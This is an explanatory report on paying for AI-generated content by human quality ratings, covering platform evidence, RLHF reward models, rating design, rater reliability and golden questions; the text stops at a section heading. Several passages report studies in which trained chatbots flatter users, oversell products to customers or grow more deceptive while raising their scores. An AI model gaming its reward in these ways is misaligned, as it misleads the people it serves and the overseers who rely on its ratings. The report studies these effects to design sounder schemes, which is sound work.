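# Paying for AI-generated content by human quality ratings: how to design the ratings and how far they resist gaming

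## What the scheme is and why it is proposed

Under the proposed scheme, people judge the quality of each AI-generated item separately, and their judgements determine what its maker earns. Most online platforms instead pay according to how many people click on an item, watch it or buy it. Developers can also use the quality judgements to train the AI system that made the item. The scheme is proposed because, once a model can write an article or render a clip for almost nothing, paying for attention rewards whoever produces the most eye-catching material in the greatest quantity.

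The scheme has four parties. The generator is the AI system that generates the content. The producer is the person or firm that runs the generator and collects the payment. The payer, which could be a platform, a publisher or a public fund, runs the scheme, sets its rules and pays producers. Raters are people who judge the quality of individual items.

Suppose a producer asks a language model, the generator, for a lentil soup recipe. The generator writes ten drafts, and the producer picks one and submits it to a recipe site, which is the payer. The site shows the recipe to five raters, who each give it a rating of one to five stars. The site then combines the ratings into a single score. If the score is a plain average, ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 give a score of 4. A payment rule turns the score into money, reach or permission to submit more. If the rule is two dollars for every point above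 3, the recipe earns two dollars, however many people read it. The producer sees the result and decides what to submit next, and either the site or the producer may use the score to train the generator.

### Why views and sales measure quality badly

Economists call an article an experience good because readers learn its quality only after they have bought it or clicked on it. Payment per click therefore depends on what the title and picture led them to expect.

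*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) extends the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars to explain what happens when buyers stop checking quality. Inspecting an item is worthwhile only if g × Δq ≥ c, where g is the reliability of the inspection, from 0 to 1, Δq is the difference in value between a good item and a poor one, and c is the cost of inspecting. Suppose a good article is worth $10 to a buyer, a poor one is worth $2, and inspection has a reliability of 0.5. The expected gain from inspecting is $4, so nobody will pay $5 to do it. Buyers then offer the average value of the articles on sale, which is $6 if half are good. A writer whose good articles cost $7 each to produce loses money and leaves. The share of good articles falls, which lowers the average value, and writers with somewhat lower costs leave next.

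Cao is concerned about losing work that draws on years of human learning, but the same arithmetic applies when a careful producer using a generator competes with a careless one. The argument assumes that the costlier work is better, since buyers lose nothing by failing to tell the two apart if the cheap work is just as good. When the costlier work is better, ratings change the arithmetic by spreading the cost of inspection across buyers. No single buyer would pay $5 for an inspection, but if 10,000 readers rely on it, it costs a twentieth of a cent each.

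Even after people have watched or read something, a platform can measure their attention accurately and still learn little about their satisfaction. YouTube acknowledged that its early recommendations, which aimed at views, favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. In 2012 it added watch time to the signals behind its recommendations, and it later reported that views immediately fell by 20%. Some creators responded by shortening their videos, hoping that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, while others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both tactics. It later found fault with watch time too, because people sometimes regret the hours they spend. In an interview covered by PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026), Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, gave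 the example of a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

Researchers outside the company have found similar gaps on other services. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking by predicted engagement with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged and hostile political content, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults assembled for themselves with a feed built to maximise engagement. The engagement feed was less similar to the young adults' feeds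 than to feeds drawn at random from the same items.

Attention and satisfaction do not always conflict. YouTube reported that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might also show people more of what they already agreed with. The evidence supports measuring satisfaction separately from attention, but it does not establish that ratings measure quality well, let alone that they would still do so once money depended on them.

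### Machine-made video on YouTube

YouTube in 2026 is an example of payment by attention when machines can make the content. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports that users upload more than 20 million videos a day. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* reports that the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new account and found that 21% of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) it received were AI-generated.

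For Shorts, YouTube pools the revenue from the ads that run between videos and sets part of it aside for music licences. It divides the rest among creators in each country by their share of "engaged views", and each creator keeps 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's worked example, a country has 100 million engaged views in a month and a creator pool of $90,000. A Short with one million of those views is allocated 1% of the pool, or $900, and its creator keeps $405. At that rate, a Short with 10,000 engaged views earns about $4, which would hardly repay an afternoon of filming. A thousand generated Shorts with 10,000 engaged views each would earn about $4,000.

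YouTube (2026) defines an engaged view as one where someone clicked to watch or kept watching past the initial seconds. Since 24 August 2026, the public counter has instead registered a view from the first frame. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* reported that many creators expected the change to reward AI slop, or careless machine-made content. The change did not affect their pay, because YouTube still calculates earnings from engaged views. But a Short can get an engaged view within seconds, before the viewer has had much chance to learn whether it is any good.

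Creative Bloq also argues that an ad-funded platform profits from attention whether or not people enjoy what they watch, while subscription music services have to protect a shared royalty pool from machine-made tracks. The contrast is weaker for Shorts than the article suggests, because every generated Short that draws engaged views also takes a share of a common pool.

YouTube does apply a test of quality when it decides which channels may join its Partner Program and earn money. Entry still depends partly on attention, since a channel needs 4,000 hours of watch time in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. Both figures double in February 2027, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026). Channels must also avoid certain kinds of content, which until July 2026 YouTube called "inauthentic content" and defined as mass-produced or repetitive.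 The current rules exclude generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content such as unrelated AI clips strung together to shock, and AI personas that pose as experts on health, law, finance or politics. Tubefilter describes the revision as clearer language for an existing policy, but the older definition dealt largely with how videos are made, whereas "unsatisfying" refers to what viewers get from them.

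Using AI does not disqualify a channel. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that the same technology produces both excellent videos and "content farming" (TechRepublic, *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, 2026). If he is right, a payer cannot judge a video's quality by whether AI was used to make it.

YouTube makes a single yes-or-no judgement about a whole channel. Reviewers cannot check every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and whatever accounts for most of its watch time. Net Influencer reports that the number of viewers who flag a video does not affect whether the channel may earn. Enforcement can also come late. The 16 channels that YouTube terminated in January 2026 had already collected 4.7 billion views and were together earning an estimated $10 million a year,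 according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026).

YouTube uses viewers' star ratings to help decide which videos to recommend, so the ratings affect creators' income only through the views that recommendations bring. In March 2026 it also began asking some viewers on phones to rate how much a video felt like AI slop on a five-point scale, without disclosing how it would use the answers. The kind of scheme this report examines would use such ratings directly in calculating payment.

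### Hanson's proposal for news

In February 2026 the economist Robin Hanson sketched a scheme of this sort for journalism on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson's general approach to reform is to find a measure of the long-term outcome people want and pay providers for achieving it. For news, he considered four things readers might want, each with a different measure.

Some people read the news to discuss it with others who have read the same thing, and they could pay for an article in proportion to how many other people will read it. For readers who want enjoyment, Hanson would frequently give them two new articles and ask which they liked more. He would use these choices to estimate personal Elo ratings for articles, and news providers would earn more for articles with higher ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the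 result is unexpected.

Readers may instead want to foresee the large-scale future of humanity. Hanson suggests testing language models on predictions of that kind and paying for each article according to how much reading it improves a model's predictions. Accuracy is the last aim, which he treats as an addition to the others. The payer would check random articles for false claims and pay more to sources that make fewer of them.

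Only the second and fourth measures involve people judging an article's quality. The first counts readers, so it has the weaknesses of any payment by attention, and the third uses a test of a machine instead of human opinion. The measures can also disagree about the same article. YouTube, for example, notes that some viewers may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and for news and information it relies on trained evaluators as well as viewer surveys. If a payer asks for a rating of "quality" without saying which aim it serves, each rater has to choose one.

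Hanson himself objects that customers dislike such methods. He thinks most people would be ashamed to choose culture by mechanical, numerical means, especially with strong financial incentives attached. He cites his own experience, in which few people have taken up his similar proposals for crime, health and careers, and acquaintances have thought less of him on learning that he uses Metacritic, which averages critics' reviews, to help pick films. One reader replied that people seem content to tap "Like" and let an algorithm use the result. This reply has some force when a platform pays, because the audience never has to consult a number when choosing what to read. It has less when readers pay for articles themselves, which is the arrangement Hanson mainly had in mind.

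### Two routes from a rating to a reward

A rating can change what a generator produces in two ways. When ratings determine pay, the producer sees which items earn more and chooses what to make accordingly. A developer can also use ratings to train the generator, making high-scoring output more likely. The reward signal is the quantity that determines the producer's pay or that the generator is trained to increase.

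The lentil soup shows what can go wrong with either. The recipe site wants dishes that turn out well, but its raters read the recipes without cooking them. Their score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the payer wants. It may be a good one at first, if cooks who write carefully also tend to test their recipes. But suppose the site pays $2 a point, and a producer can gain a point either by spending $10 on testing to improve the dish or by spending 10 cents on more appetising adjectives. The testing loses $8, while the adjectives make a profit of $1.90. Adding the adjectives is gaming, which means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. The general tendency is called Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described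 it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy.

Training can produce the same result without anyone choosing it. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of recipes and pick the better one in each. A developer uses several thousand of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' preferences by assigning each recipe a number, r. In the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers recipe A to recipe B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The generator then writes new recipes, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator towards whatever scored well. This cycle can run many thousands of times without a rater. If the raters tended to prefer recipes with more adjectives, the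 reward model will probably give those recipes higher scores, and training will make the generator use more adjectives.

Meta has used this approach commercially, with clicks in place of raters. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took past advertisements that differed only in their text and treated the version with the higher click rate as the preferred one. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a language model. In a ten-week experiment in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those given the new model got click rates 6.7% higher than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The team describes the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. It also had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.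 The experiment is good evidence that training moves a generator towards its reward signal in real use, but much weaker evidence about anything the signal leaves out. In simulated markets, El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that models trained to win over audiences mostly became more deceptive as well.

The two routes differ in how easily a payer can reverse them. A payer who finds a fault in the payment rule can change it, which gives producers a reason to change what they do. A trained generator's learned behavior persists until someone retrains it, and affects every later task, including work for people who never took part in the scheme. The routes can also combine, because a producer who has collected enough scores can fit a private reward model to them and train a generator against it, whether or not the payer intended that use.

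### The question in testable form

Such a scheme works only if the score keeps tracking quality as producers optimise harder. Testing this requires a second measure of quality that producers have not been working to raise. This could be a reference rating, which is a slow, careful or expert judgement of an item. For the soup, a cook would follow the recipe and taste the result. Reference ratings cost too much to collect for every item, so the payer would run an audit, checking a random sample of items or ratings against them.

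The investigator would then vary the pressure on the score. For example, the producer might choose the best of ten drafts and then the best of a thousand, the payer might pay more per point, or a developer might train the generator for longer. At each level, the investigator compares the average score with the average reference rating. If both rise, the extra effort is improving quality. If the score rises while the reference rating stays flat or falls, producers are gaming the score, and the level at which this begins shows how much pressure that way of rating can withstand. A score that tracks quality when producers choose among ten drafts may stop doing so when they choose among a thousand, so a trial with a few human writers cannot show that the same ratings will remain reliable once a generator has trained on them.

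## Choosing what to rate and when to ask

To pay for quality, a payer has to turn it into a question a rater can answer. Someone given the lentil soup recipe could say whether they enjoyed it, whether it helped them cook, whether its instructions were correct, or whether they would pay for another recipe from the same source. Each question gives a generator a different way to raise its score without improving. The payer must also choose the form of the answer and how long to wait before asking.

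### Enjoyment, usefulness, accuracy or willingness to pay

Enjoyment is the easiest quality to ask about, because readers know what they enjoyed. It is a reasonable target for fiction or music, but when people want information or advice, a generator can raise it with flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative chatbots, one participant recognised that a chatbot's praise was inflated and did not mind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of an AI assistant. The share of thumbs-up was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs, than in conversations overall. Users chose whether to rate, so those who did may not be typical.

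Content is useful if it helped someone do something. Raters who have not cooked the soup can only predict whether the recipe will help, and a generator can make their prediction more favorable by sounding confident and leaving out drawbacks.

Raters can check accuracy against outside evidence, which is an advantage, but a generator can raise its accuracy by saying less. For example, replacing "simmer for 25 minutes" with "cook until tender" removes the risk of error but makes a recipe less helpful. Raters also don't always agree about accuracy as much as the raw figures suggest. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged the same comments from reviews of scientific papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. But two people will often agree by chance when nearly all answers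 fall on one side. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Gwet's AC1, which lopsided answers affect less, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Accuracy's advantage over significance in rater agreement therefore depends heavily on which statistic the payer trusts.

Willingness to pay again reflects both quality and price, and publishers have tried to measure it indirectly. According to Digiday's *‘Value is a proxy’*, several asked readers a single question at the end of a story, on the theory that how much readers value a story indicates whether they will pay. Business Insider's subscription service asked how "valuable" the story was, The Athletic asked what readers thought of it, and Mic had asked in 2015 whether it was worth their time. A producer could raise this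 kind of rating by holding back the most useful part for the next instalment. Actual renewals are harder to fake than survey answers, but they arrive slowly and reflect a whole publication, so they are weak evidence of the quality of any one item.

### Scales, comparisons and checklists

An absolute scale, such as one to five stars, gives every item its own number, which a payer can easily convert into money. But people use scales differently. When eight people scored image captions for *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.65, while the average of all eight had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference scores. Personal habits cancel out when the same people rate everything. On a platform, different people rate each item, so a recipe rated by five lenient people earns more than an equally good one rated by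 stricter people. Ratings also tend to cluster near the top of a scale, so a generator may gain more by avoiding anything that could annoy a rater than by making a good item excellent.

Comparing two items removes the problem of lenient raters, but it shows only which item is better, and both may be bad. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a generator can do well by adding a small, visible advantage to every item, such as a warmer opening. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that comparisons can favour systems that make rare but serious errors. For example, if a generator's recipes were slightly more appealing than a rival's 95 times out of 100 and dangerous the other five, it would win 95% of its comparisons.

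Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Raters scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and compared the two answers directly, with ties allowed. The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one method and a preference in the other. When both methods produced a preference, they favoured the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Even within comparisons, one rater matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

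Whether raters score answers on a scale or compare them can decide which producer earns more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scale ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI system, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same generator. When people compared the picks with answers from a rival model, the picks based on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, those based on scale ratings won 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers won 33.9%. When people scored the answers on a scale, that advantage disappeared. The picks based on comparisons gained 4.3 percentage points over random answers, and those based on scale ratings gained 5.

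AI judges also seem more consistent when they compare answers. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges' assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared each answer with a reference answer and at 0.36 when they scored answers separately. The comparisons also matched human rankings more often, although ranking is itself a kind of comparison, which may have favoured them.

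A checklist splits quality into separate questions, such as whether the recipe lists every ingredient and gives cooking times. It shows producers what to fix, but it measures only what is on the list, and a generator can satisfy it with one thin sentence per item. The payer also has to decide how much each item counts. The payer can infer these weights from readers' choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did for chatbot answers that drew on personal information about the user. A language model was shown which answers people preferred and proposed about a dozen criteria, and a statistical model then learned how much each one mattered. The weighted checklist predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices had not been used to build it, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the checklist.

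### How steady ratings are before anyone games them

If a person gives the same item two different ratings, at least one reflects something other than the item. Test-retest reliability is the consistency of ratings over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same item in 68% of them. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one item much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The 59% figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance, though it rests on only 29 comparisons. Payments that reward slight preferences may therefore depend largely on chance.

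Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for unplanned repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated very similar material twice, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache got scores of 89 and 15 from a single person.

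Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how often people contradict themselves on exact repeats. The 20% figure may include some deserved differences in score, because the two answers were not identical in 71 of the 136 pairs. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real opinion, which is plausible for a greeting, but they relied on their own reading of each case. A payer could reduce this kind of inconsistency by letting raters answer "no opinion".

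Ratings also depend on how an item is worded. In PluriHarms, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Averaging may not remove such errors, because the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The researchers treat this difference as a bias, but it could partly reflect the limits of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

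Other tasks produce much steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Although individual raters were consistent, they disagreed considerably with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

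More raters can make up for this if their errors are independent. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts for originality and attractiveness. The reliability of their average rating was about 0.4 for both qualities, where 1 means no rater error. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is one rater's reliability. Setting R to 0.4 and k to 5 gives an r of about 0.12. With raters that reliable, a payer would need about 30 per text to raise the reliability of the average to 0.8.

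Asking raters to explain their ratings may be a poor check, because people can fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this failure, called choice blindness, by having 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the 20 choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the decision. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

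The experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can choose well and then forget what they chose. Wu also counted participants who noticed a swap but said nothing as having missed it, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Still, a payer can learn little from a fluent explanation about whether the rating was sound.

Wu then reversed some of the comparisons in a large training set to see how wrong labels affect a reward model. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models predicted people's choices only 0.9 percentage points less accurately, which few developers would notice. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of comparisons were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger model. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed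 the signal, and did far more harm than reversing the 30% with the widest. People also contradict themselves most often on close comparisons.

### Asking at once or after the consequences

An immediate rating is cheap to collect, and almost any reader can give one. But a rating of advice measures what readers expect to happen, and the generator has just shaped their expectations. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried asking for ratings after people knew the outcome.

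In their main experiment, a customer with a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The customer then buys one of the products or leaves. In ordinary RLHF, a rater would judge the conversation at this point. In RLHS, the rater judges it only after a language model has simulated what happens next and revealed whether the purchase meets the requirement. The chatbot gains nothing from overselling, because the simulated outcome does not depend on its claims.

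Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true benefit separately. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. In tests with simulated customers, one chatbot trained on immediate judgements averaged −0.71, although its satisfaction ratings were near the maximum. Training on hindsight judgements raised the average benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very precise.

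Language models provided the ratings during training. To test the results on people, Liang and colleagues assigned 200 participants to one of two chatbots across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgements |
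|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Payment based on immediate ratings would have been almost equal for the two chatbots. But the participants learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes, so the study tested the effect of better information, not the effect of living with a television for months.

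Raters who know how their own purchase turned out may still not know what they missed. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight judgements recommended a $950 model and didn't mention that a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and, not knowing about the cheaper one, would have had no reason to complain about paying $180 more.

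Simulation avoids the delay during training, but a payer who wants real outcomes has to wait. Liang and colleagues assume that each period matters γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a share γ^(N+1) of the possible benefit is still unknown after N further periods. If the periods are months and γ is 0.9, that is 48% after six months and 25% after a year. Many products need much less time. For example, a buyer discovers a television's resolution on the first day. While the payer waits, the producer goes unpaid, some readers stop answering messages, and unrelated events such as a damaged delivery start to affect the ratings.

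### What platforms report about asking

Large platforms have compared asking users questions with measuring their clicks and viewing time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which were already asking users about individual items. Platforms usually put such questions to a random sample of users, so the answers are more representative than likes, which come disproportionately from a small group of very active users.

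Facebook tried this on political posts in 2020. In a 15-day test, it ranked them partly by how likely users were to say that a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with users staying on the service for longer, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Short tests can also mislead. When Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but was less active than other users after two years.

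Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a more recent comparison. The company asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by its older rules, and with 63.2% of those identified by a model trained on the survey answers. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.8% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. However, the survey measures only interest, so a misleading video about diets can still get a high rating from someone interested in diets.

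Platforms have also had the problems researchers find in smaller studies. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that asking whether a post makes you angry gives different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

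Few people answer surveys, so platforms use models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can improve ranking across billions of recommendations, but they are much too weak to determine what one video should earn.

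### A worked choice: machine-written buying guides

A payer who commissions AI-written guides to dishwashers should ask readers how useful a guide was, and check its accuracy separately by comparing a sample of its claims with manufacturers' specifications. Enjoyment is the wrong thing to rate, because readers want a dishwasher that meets their needs at a fair price. Asking whether they would pay for another guide is also a poor test, because the answer depends heavily on how convincing this one felt.

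A direct comparison would be impractical, because few people will buy two dishwashers to find out which guide was better. A short checklist of facts is more suitable: what the reader needed, what they bought, whether it had the features they needed and how much they paid. These answers should be more consistent than a score out of 100, and the payer can check some of them against receipts.

The best time to ask is probably about a month after the reader opens the guide. That leaves time for delivery and a few dozen washes, but most breakdowns happen later. The payer should ask a random sample of all readers, including those who bought nothing, because a guide is also useful if it helps someone avoid a bad purchase.

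The chatbot experiment's measure of benefit can turn the answers into a score. Suppose 100 readers of a cautious guide reply. Sixty bought suitable machines, and on average the cheapest suitable option cost 80% of what they paid. Ten bought unsuitable machines and 30 bought nothing. The score is (60 × 0.8 − 10) / 100, or 0.38. A more enthusiastic guide persuades 90 out of 100 readers to buy, but only 55 of the machines are suitable, at the same average price ratio. Its score is (55 × 0.8 − 35) / 100, or 0.09. Payment by sales would favour the enthusiastic guide, and ratings on the day of reading might too.

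The payer should find the cheapest suitable option in a catalogue instead of asking the reader, who may never have heard of the $770 dishwasher. A generator could still raise its score by writing only for people whose needs almost any machine would meet. To prevent this, the payer can specify the needs each guide must cover and compare scores only between guides written for the same readers.

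## Recruiting raters and paying them to judge honestly

A payer can get ratings from the people who bought or read an item, from volunteers, from a hired crowd or from experts. These groups differ in which qualities they judge well and in how much a member gains by not bothering to judge.

### Who can judge what, and at what cost

Buyers know whether the lentil soup tasted good or the dishwasher met their needs. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that people who buy a product form an opinion of it anyway, so the payer only has to persuade them to report it. A hired rater has to do extra work to form an opinion. Buyers' answers cost the payer little, and a buyer who answers at random saves a few seconds and earns nothing. But buyers also gain nothing from answering carefully, and most ignore surveys.

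Volunteers contribute because they enjoy the subject or the company. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, count Wikipedia and Reddit among the sources of the best human contributions, although neither relies on paying contributors. But volunteers choose what they rate, so a site with 10,000 generated recipes may get many ratings for the cakes and none for the lentil soup. They have no financial reason to rate carelessly, but some may have a favourite to promote, and organised groups can exploit an open vote.

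A hired crowd will rate whatever the payer chooses. Most raters can tell whether a recipe is clear and appealing, but few will cook it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid its raters $12 an hour, the rate recommended by Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. At that rate, a rater who spends two minutes reading a recipe costs 40 cents, and five raters cost $2. Prolific charges companies a further 42.8%, according to Hu and Zhao's *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, which brings the total to $2.86. Under the rule of two dollars for every point above 3, a recipe that scores 4 earns its producer only $2, so judging it costs more than the reward. Raters also have a strong incentive to rush, because one who clicks after ten seconds instead of two minutes still collects 40 cents, or $144 an hour if there are enough recipes to rate.

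Experts can catch mistakes that a crowd would miss, such as an unsafe way of storing cooked lentils. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments. At $50 an hour, a cook who spent an hour making the soup would cost 25 times what the recipe earns. Experts can also earn more by rushing, and some clients encourage it. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert says that an AI company slashed the time allowed for each task and that workers who ran over lost their pay for that task.

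### Why the payer cannot see careless work

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The payer, or principal, wants careful judgement but sees only the finished ratings. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes picks answers at random and sometimes picks the worst one on purpose. The company can't check these ratings as it could check arithmetic, because a question such as which of two soups sounds nicer has no correct answer. A rater who disagrees with everyone else may be careless or may have different tastes.

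Careless raters are harder to detect on items where careful raters often disagree. Suppose a rater judges half the items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful raters pick the more popular of two recipes 60% of the time, this rater picks it 55% of the time, and the payer would need about 400 comparisons from that person before the gap was twice the likely sampling error. If careful raters pick the more popular recipe 95% of the time, this rater picks it only 72.5% of the time, and about 16 comparisons are enough.

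### Planted questions with known answers

The payer can therefore plant some easy "golden questions" among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement as a game. The payer first sets a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark. The rater then decides how much attention to pay, weighing the chance of the bonus against the effort. The payer then estimates the rater's attention from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate meets the pass mark.

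Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so a rater who might fail through bad luck wants higher pay to compensate. If the rater's effort stayed the same, the role of luck would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. But a rater facing a more precise test can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, where luck matters again. Even with the best contract, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and so does the payer's loss compared with being able to dictate the rater's effort. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 cuts that loss by a factor of about 2.4.

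The theory implies that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. To find some, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select pairs of chatbot answers where it could predict with near certainty which one people would prefer. Among the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions, the model's choice matched people's choices more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets.

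They then recruited 90 raters through Prolific. Each received £1 for choosing the safer of two chatbot answers nine times, and another 50p for getting both golden questions right. For half the raters, the golden questions looked like the rest. For the other half, the golden questions included an instruction to select a particular answer, as attention checks in surveys often do. With the disguised questions, raters who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven questions, and those who did not scored 81.1%. With the labelled questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions seem to identify careful raters better, although with 45 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

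The experiment offered everyone the bonus, so it could not show whether the bonus made people try harder. The seven other questions had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the results about close comparisons. The experiment also used only two golden questions, far fewer than the few tens to a hundred that Liu and colleagues recommend. If one item in ten is golden, a rater has to judge 300 items to answer 30 golden ones. Reusing a small set makes it easier for raters to learn which questions are golden.

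Golden questions also offer little protection against raters who copy a chatbot's answers. The pairs on which a reward model is most certain are probably easy for a chatbot too, so these raters should collect the bonus every time.

### Paying raters for agreement beyond chance

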